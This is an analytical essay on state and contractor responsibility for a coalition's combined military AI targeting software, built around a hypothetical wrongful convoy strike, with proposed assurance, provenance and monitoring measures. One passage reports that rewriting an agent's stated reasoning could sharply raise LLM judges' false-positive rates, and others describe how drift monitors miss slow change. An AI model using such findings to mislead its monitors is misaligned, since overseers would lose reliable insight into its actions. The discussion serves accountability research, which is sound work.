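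The example is invented, and it describes practical control better than it describes the law. State A keeps all its legal duties when State D connects its program. If State A's officer approves a strike, her conduct is still attributable to State A. But State A may no longer be able to show that it took proper precautions, because State D now holds the relevant information.

### Why it is hard to prove who did what

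In June 2015, a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, setting off a blast that killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not acknowledge its part until 2019. Until then, the victims' families had no official confirmation of which coalition member had carried out the attack. A Dutch commission of inquiry found in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American information about the target. If a coalition used a combined AI system, victims' families might know which state carried out an attack and still not learn which state's software had proposed it.

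The ICJ also will not rule on one state's responsibility if it would first have to decide whether another state, which is absent and has not consented, acted lawfully. A claim that State B assisted an unlawful strike requires showing that the strike was unlawful, so it might fail if States A and C refused to take part in the case. Nauru's case against Australia suggests that a claim against State A for its own approval is less likely to fail for this reason.

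Investigators may also lack the right to inspect the software. Under American procurement rules, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it, and commercial software usually comes with the supplier's ordinary licence. State A might be free to run a classifier but not to examine its training data or pass it to State B. Investigators would then need the developer's cooperation to find out whether the training data included surplus army trucks in civilian use.

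*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, argues that allies may be reluctant to share the data that military AI needs and may disagree about how to use the technology. Later work on AI agents adds that software may leave out the conditions attached to information when summarising it. For example, State B might allow its flags to be used to warn convoys but not to select targets. If the orchestration layer dropped that restriction, the officer could use the flags to select targets without knowing she was breaking it. State B could cite the restriction to show that it never meant to support strikes, but this would be less convincing if State B knew that the software ignored such limits.

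Allies may have different legal duties. If State A is a party to Additional Protocol I and State C is not, State A must follow the protocol's rules on precautions, while State C is bound only by those that are also customary law. The same strike could then breach an obligation of one state but not the other.

### What the companies owe

The law of state responsibility does not by itself make the integrator liable, because the integrator is a company. Article 8 would attribute the company's conduct to a state if the company had acted on that state's instructions, or if the state had directed or controlled the specific operation. A decision to bypass the analyst would therefore count as State A's if its staff told the engineers to do it. The decision to multiply the two error rates probably would not be attributable to State A if the engineers made it on their own.

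Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that the opacity of AI makes it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation. It prefers the looser "overall control" test used by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. But the International Law Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding a different question, namely which rules of humanitarian law applied to the conflict. Neither test is needed for a state's regular forces, so State A would still answer for its own decision to rely on the company's summary.

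Companies mainly answer under their contracts and under national law. A typical contract says what the product must do, how the buyer will test it and how much the supplier must pay if it fails. In the convoy case, the integrator had promised complete summaries on time and had delivered them. If State A compensated the families, it might therefore be unable to recover the money from the integrator under the contract. Even if the integrator had broken its promise, a $2 million cap on liability would leave State A to pay $10 million of the $12 million. The families had no contract with anyone, so they would have to bring a claim under national law.

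In the United States, they would probably face the government contractor defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, the co-pilot of a Marine Corps helicopter, drowned after it crashed into the sea. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions hold:

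- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

If State A were the United States, the integrator would have trouble meeting the first condition. A requirement for complete summaries on time does not specify how to combine two error rates, so the government had not approved the faulty method. Suppliers of commercial language models might also have a weak defence. The court observed that if the government orders a stock helicopter by model number, it has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens.

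The requirement to warn was meant to stop contractors from hiding risks. But it covers only dangers that the supplier knows about, and a company that never ran a joint test may have nothing to disclose. If courts applied the defence broadly to combined systems, they could reward suppliers for not checking for dangers.

American law can also prevent foreign victims of combat from winning compensation in court. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims, mainly because American law excludes government liability for combat activities, and held that the companies could not be liable either. Courts have since disagreed about how much of this protection contractors share.

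There are also good reasons not to hold every supplier liable. The developer of State A's classifier could not have known that the classifier's output would be merged with an unchecked flag. On a classified network, a developer may not see how people use its model at all, and contractual restrictions, such as those at issue in the Anthropic dispute, do not let the developer watch for violations. American product law similarly does not generally hold the maker of a sound component liable for a dangerous finished product unless the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component. The classifier's developer took no such part in the integration, which was the integrator's main job.

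### Is existing law enough?

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) accepts that some military AI may complicate individual responsibility but argues that it raises no unique problems for state responsibility. She attributes the difficulties to older weaknesses in humanitarian law, especially its unclear treatment of honest mistakes. Some governments took a similar position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. On this view, a coalition needs no special rules, because each member remains bound by its own duties whatever its partners do.

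This is largely right for the states that approve and carry out an attack. State A cannot escape responsibility by blaming State B's tool, nor can State C by pointing to State A's approval. Their conduct is already attributable to them, and a new treaty on AI would not make it more so. The problem of honest mistakes also arises without AI, as the attack on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed.

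The argument is weaker for states that supply information. Each state in the convoy coalition could comply with its own duties, as courts now tend to read them, while the connection between their programs remained unsafe. State B had no clear obligation to tell its allies about the analyst, and no state had a clear obligation to review the combined programs. Allies could create both obligations by agreement, without changing the general law.

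The view also depends on someone being able to prove what happened. To show that State A neglected feasible precautions, the families' state would need to know what the officer saw, which programs contributed to it and who approved connecting those programs. The records might be split among three countries and a company, or might never have been kept.

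## What would make responsibility traceable in practice?

Responsibility is easier to trace if one person has accepted the whole combined system before anyone uses it, and if every recommendation carries a record of where it came from. Someone who has to sign for the system has a reason to ask how its programs depend on one another while there is still time to change them. The records help an inquiry, and also an officer who can read them before she fires. Richard and colleagues caution that many of the technical methods for this exist only in preprints and have not been validated in command and control.

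### An assurance case for the whole

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It contains claims about what has to be true, evidence from tests and other observations, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claims. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's laboratory Dstl, notes that the evidence often comes from different parties, as it would in a coalition.

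The convoy coalition had four good test reports as evidence, but no argument that this evidence applied to the four programs together. Anyone writing that argument would have had to state an assumption such as "an analyst has confirmed every flag that reaches the planner", which State B's staff could have told them was false. An assurance case helps mainly by making people write such assumptions down, so it cannot help with an assumption that nobody thinks of.

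Britain already requires some of this. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), directive JSP 936, requires a model to come with information about its assumptions, dependencies and known weaknesses. The person who owns the risk must have access to that information before anyone reuses the model. Under such a rule, the convoy's integrator should have learned that State B's flags needed an analyst and that State C's planner needed confirmed targets.

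The number of tests limits how low a failure rate one can claim. If a system passes all of 300 realistic tests, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about 1 per cent of the time. One would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to claim, with the same confidence, a failure rate below one in 10,000.

Richard and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently support a broad claim about how a whole system of agents will behave, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. They propose ten:

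| Claim | What someone would have to show | A possible source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | People trust the agent only for a stated role and context | Tests sampled from those conditions |
| Correct path | Evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks acceptable | Step-by-step review of recorded runs |
| Executable constraints | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Attempts to get forbidden actions past the checker |
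| Discrimination | Monitors can tell a change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Many runs of the same task |
| Diagnosis | Investigators can find what changed the behaviour and judge whether the change was justified | Replays with one stored item altered |
| Correction | A correction reaches everything that relied on the mistake in time | Planted errors that testers later withdraw |
| Composition | Confidence in the parts also holds for the whole | The same scenarios with the parts connected differently |
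| Interfaces | Testers can observe what passes between agents | Deliberately altered messages |
| Attribution and propagation | Investigators can trace a failure to its origin and know how errors spread | Faults planted at handovers |
| Emergence | Monitors can detect new capabilities or goals | Long-term measurement of the group's behaviour |

Checking an agent's recorded steps is laborious, so developers often have another model do it. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, could raise such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. They recommend using these judges to decide which runs people should examine, not to certify a system. The ten claims also leave out whether people can supervise the system, which the paper calls the largest gap.

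### The four claims about composition

To support the composition claim, testers run representative scenarios on the assembled system, vary the connections between its parts, and compare the results with predictions from tests of the individual agents. Suppose the coalition had run 200 recorded columns of known identity through its software, with and without State B's analyst. If the software proposed 2 wrongful strikes with the analyst and 11 without, the coalition would have a rough estimate of how many wrongful proposals the analyst's check prevented, and anyone who later removed the check could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

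The comparison would show this only if the recordings included refugees in army trucks and the difference was larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Richard and colleagues also recommend attacking the assembled system as an enemy would, but no public protocol for this exists. When a new agent joins, certifying that agent alone should not count as evidence about the new group.

The interface claim is about the text that agents send one another. Testers can alter these messages in many small ways and watch what the next agent does, a method called fuzzing. They might add the words "no analyst has reviewed this flag" to half the messages. If State C's planner proposed the same strikes either way, the coalition would learn that passing on the warning was useless unless the planner also changed. The tests should also vary the commander's order, because agents have to interpret it too.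 Allies could also agree to hand over tasks in a fixed format that records who gave authority to whom.

To assess attribution and propagation, testers plant a known error at one handover and record how far it travels and whether anything stops it. They can use the 14 types of failure identified by Cemri, Pan and colleagues as a checklist. Another proposal is to put independent checking agents at each handover and save the system's state so that people can reverse a mistake. Such agents would still have passed the convoy summary, which was well formed but wrong.

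Claims about emergence are the hardest to support, because testers don't know what they are looking for. One proposal tracks 12 aspects of a group's behaviour, such as how consistently agents respond and how they coordinate. A large change could trigger a new approval, but nobody has validated the thresholds for how large it must be. These measures would probably have missed the convoy problem, since the coalition's software may have behaved the same way from its first night.

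### What official guidance requires

British policy requires people to consider how AI systems affect one another, but its provisions on combinations do not expressly require a test of the combined system. In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks recommended practice. Project teams must consider emergent effects and cascading failures between systems, and they should understand how their AI behaves alongside other systems. If they demonstrated its performance outside the final operational system, they must analyse and mitigate the differences. A strict inspector might read these provisions together as requiring a joint test, but a project team under pressure could probably satisfy them with a written analysis.

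In a 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence called the directive its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely. However, the directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an aiming point, because many supporting tools were still in development. Its second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not publicly available, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an undated page on a British training website. The directive is to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

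*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that in the United States, instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks add detail. The two main publications of 2025 are both Department of Defense guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). Advice in either guidebook to test a whole combination of systems would not by itself require a programme to do so.

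The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has more force. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But if officials treat each program in a combination as a separate system, every test could follow the procedures and the connections between them could still go untested. The department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI-enabled systems and that the methods are still emerging.

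NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in November 2024, according to JSP 936. A certificate for each ally's program would not cover the connections between programs unless the standard included them.

Cost is another obstacle. The Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, warns that routine live tests of systems of systems will become prohibitively expensive and that satellites can now observe tests in the open. The ministry wants to simulate more of these tests but says that organisational and technical complexity currently prevents this for systems of systems. Allies could rehearse a combination of systems on the ministry's existing multinational simulation network, which is separate from live operations.

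### Rules and limits that software can enforce

A bounded mission defines what the combination is for, where and when people may use it, and which inputs it may rely on. The coalition might have approved its software for two weeks to find armoured columns in one sector, using drone footage and reviewed flags. Software can check the sector, the date and whether the flags were reviewed, but a person has to suspend the approval if refugees enter the sector.

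The software that enforces such rules runs at the point where an agent's output becomes an action, such as a message to a missile battery. In one design, engineers write a policy defining what the agent may do and verify it mathematically before deployment. During operations, the software only has to compare each proposed action with the policy, which takes little time. The method suits precise boundaries better than a commander's intent, because an order in ordinary language is usually too vague to verify. Evaluations of such software have so far covered a narrow range of conditions.

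A checker also creates a point where someone has to take responsibility. If it blocks an unreviewed flag and an officer overrides the block, the record shows that she knew about the missing review. Holding her responsible is fair only if overriding is a real choice. If the checker blocks forty sound proposals a night, officers will start overriding it by habit.

### One person who accepts the remaining risk

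Testing cannot remove all the risk, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under JSP 936, each major British defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When an AI system passes from developers to an operational unit, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. The directive also requires a statement of who is ultimately responsible in every agreed context of use, and a review of this whenever the context changes. Using State B's flags for strikes instead of for its own analysts' work would have been such a change.

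An officer who signs for risks that somebody has described accepts a narrower responsibility than the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens propose. For a combination of systems, the signed document could list the programs and their versions, the human checks each one relies on, the tests that were not done, and the date the acceptance ends. In February 2026 The Forge, an Australian defence website, published a proposal that armed forces define who validates, approves and monitors an AI system, and who acts on its output. If these are different people, one of them still needs the authority to refuse the whole combination.

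Three sovereign states may never agree to give one officer that authority. A weaker arrangement might have been enough in the convoy case. State A could have named someone to decide which outside information its own officers may act on. That person would have had no power over States B or C, but the strike needed State A's approval. The arrangement fails if the person signs without asking questions, or asks and gets an incomplete answer.

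### Records that travel with a recommendation

A provenance record shows where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. For each recommendation, it would give the sources, the time of the original observation, the version of each program, and whether anyone had checked the result. A general web standard for such records already exists, and researchers have extended it to cover the instructions agents receive and the tools they use. The extended records form a graph that links each conclusion to its evidence.

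One line of the graph on the convoy officer's screen might have read "movement flag from State B, footage 11 minutes old, no analyst review". She would then have known whom to call and what to ask. The full graph could have hundreds of entries, so somebody has to decide beforehand which few facts an officer needs.

A program has to write these records when it creates each item, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later. Richard and colleagues think deployed systems rarely do this. The records can also be falsely reassuring. If the classifier and the movement tool had used different cameras, the graph would have shown two separate sources, even though a single bombardment had misled both programs.

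### Monitoring and expiry

To notice a change in the system's behaviour, people need to know how much it normally varies. Suppose testers repeatedly run the software on the same 100 recorded columns, and it proposes between 6 and 14 strikes each time. A later result of 12 would be within the normal range, but 25 would indicate a change.

Live results are harder to interpret because the war changes too. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as approved and give it a sample of the same live inputs. If the live system proposes 25 strikes and the frozen copy proposes 11, the difference probably comes from what the live system has accumulated since approval. But the frozen copy shares any fault present at approval, so this comparison would not have alerted the coalition to the missing analyst.

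Monitors that update their baseline over time can miss a slow change. If strike proposals rise by 5 per cent a week and the baseline rises with them, no single week looks unusual, yet after 20 weeks the system is proposing more than two and a half times as many strikes as at the start. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a fixed baseline as well.

They also propose that test evidence should expire and that a named owner should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Some changes, such as a new partner, data source or model, could end an approval immediately. Others could stay within a range approved in advance, as American regulators allow for medical devices. Approvals also need a fixed expiry date, because a change in what people do may leave no trace in the software. Even then, if the coalition had dropped State B's analyst on the third day of a 30-day approval, the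 problem could have gone unexamined for another 27 days.

Nobody yet knows how much change should trigger a new test. Commanders also need a fallback for when evidence expires in the middle of a battle, such as using the software to find vehicles but not to propose strikes. Without one, they will probably extend the expiry date each time.

### Disconnecting one system

JSP 936 requires people to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. In a combination, they would ideally remove the faulty program and keep the rest running. This needs preparation, because the remaining programs form a different combination. With six programs, there are 6 ways to remove one and 15 ways to remove two, so somebody should have tried 21 reduced combinations beforehand. The Pentagon's long effort to stop using Claude shows how hard removing even one model can be.

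Disconnecting a program also leaves its earlier conclusions in place. Switching off the movement tool would not change the merged summary that included State B's flag, the proposal that drew on that summary, or the record of an approved target that drew on the proposal. Researchers have proposed recording which items derive from which, so that withdrawing one can also correct those derived from it, but the other programs may act on the old information before the correction arrives.

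### Replay, and why a log does not identify the cause

After a wrongful strike, investigators would want to run the software again. Replay tools record everything an agent receives from outside, such as a model's answers and search results, and supply it again during the rerun. Investigators can then reproduce the recorded run and change one input to see what difference it makes.

A log alone shows only which programs took part and what they read. Suppose the planner read a weather report, a three-day-old report of enemy trucks and the merged summary before it proposed the strike. The log would list all three, although the weather report may not have influenced the proposal. To find out whether the old truck report mattered, investigators have to remove it and rerun the planner many times, because its output varies.

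Suppose the planner proposes the strike in 27 of 30 replays with the old report and in 9 of 30 without it. The report clearly made a strike more likely, but the planner would probably have proposed about a third of those strikes anyway, and the replays cannot establish whether this strike was one of them. Because every step in the convoy case was necessary, even a perfect experiment would not settle who was at fault, and an inquiry would still have to ask what each person should have known.

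Replay has practical limits too. If investigators change an input, the agent may try to retrieve information that nobody recorded. Investigators also need the same version of each model, so contracts would have to require suppliers to keep old versions. If a ministry replaces a commercial model every few months, its supplier could have to preserve several versions a year.

### Shared logs and joint investigation

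Each member of a coalition holds its own records, so allies could agree before an operation on what each will record, how long to keep it, and who may see it if civilians die. They would also need to synchronize their clocks. If State A's clock ran 40 seconds ahead of State C's, the combined log could show State C launching the missile before State A approved it.

Instead of sharing its full log as events happen, each state could send its partners a digital fingerprint of the log every hour, a short code calculated from the contents. If the state later handed over the log, the others could check that nobody had altered it since the fingerprint was sent. They could not tell from the fingerprint whether the log was complete, and a state could still refuse to hand it over.

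### What would have reached the officer in time?

A British training case describes a commander who approves a strike recommended by an AI system with flawed data on civilian movements. AI Knowledge Tree's *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had stressed the limits of its data or required another check. The case involves only one AI system, so its developer could add the warning. In the convoy case, another company's software also had to keep the warning when it merged its inputs.

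| Measure | What the officer would have known before firing | What the inquiry would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance case for the whole | Possibly that flags needed a review, through a briefing | The assumptions that people had written down |
| Rule requiring an analyst's signature | That the software had blocked the proposal, and why | A record of any override |
| Named accepting authority | Nothing directly, but that person might have barred unreviewed flags | Someone who had to explain the decision |
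| Provenance on her screen | That no analyst had seen the flag | The path from footage to summary |
| Monitoring for changed behaviour | Probably nothing | Evidence that the fault was there from the start |
| Expiry of test evidence | Nothing, unless the approval had already lapsed | The date of the last valid test |
| Power to disconnect | Nothing, unless someone had already found the fault | A record of who could have acted |
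| Replay and shared logs | Nothing | How each input affected the proposal |

Only the signature rule and the provenance record would have reached her reliably that night. Both depend on someone in State B having explained why the analyst mattered.

### Do the measures cost too much?

Some of these measures would slow an attack down. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a continuous archive of what AI systems and their operators do. It accepts that human review causes delay but argues that review allows better judgement. The delay may be smaller than it sounds. If an analyst needed two minutes to check each flagged target, the Iran war's average of 173 targets a day would take less than six hours of work. The war's first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have needed four or five analysts on eight-hour shifts. Two minutes is too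 long for a ship under missile attack, which is a good reason to have different rules for air defence and for strikes on trucks on a farm track.

Secrecy is a stronger objection, because a full provenance record could reveal where an ally's sensors are or whose telephone it is tapping. JSP 936 accepts that security may prevent full disclosure and calls for other ways to give people enough understanding. An ally could state that nobody has reviewed a report, or that it is three hours old, without naming the source. It is harder to reveal that two secret reports depend on the same informant, and an officer who doesn't know this may count one source twice. A small team with access to both allies' secrets could check for such overlaps, if the allies trusted it.

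Any of these measures can also become a formality. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only the appearance of assurance. An integrator could submit 400 pages of test results for the convoy software, and a busy general could sign them without learning about the analyst. One safeguard is to write down, before testing starts, which results would lead to refusal. Another is to publish how often the accepting authority has refused or restricted a combination.
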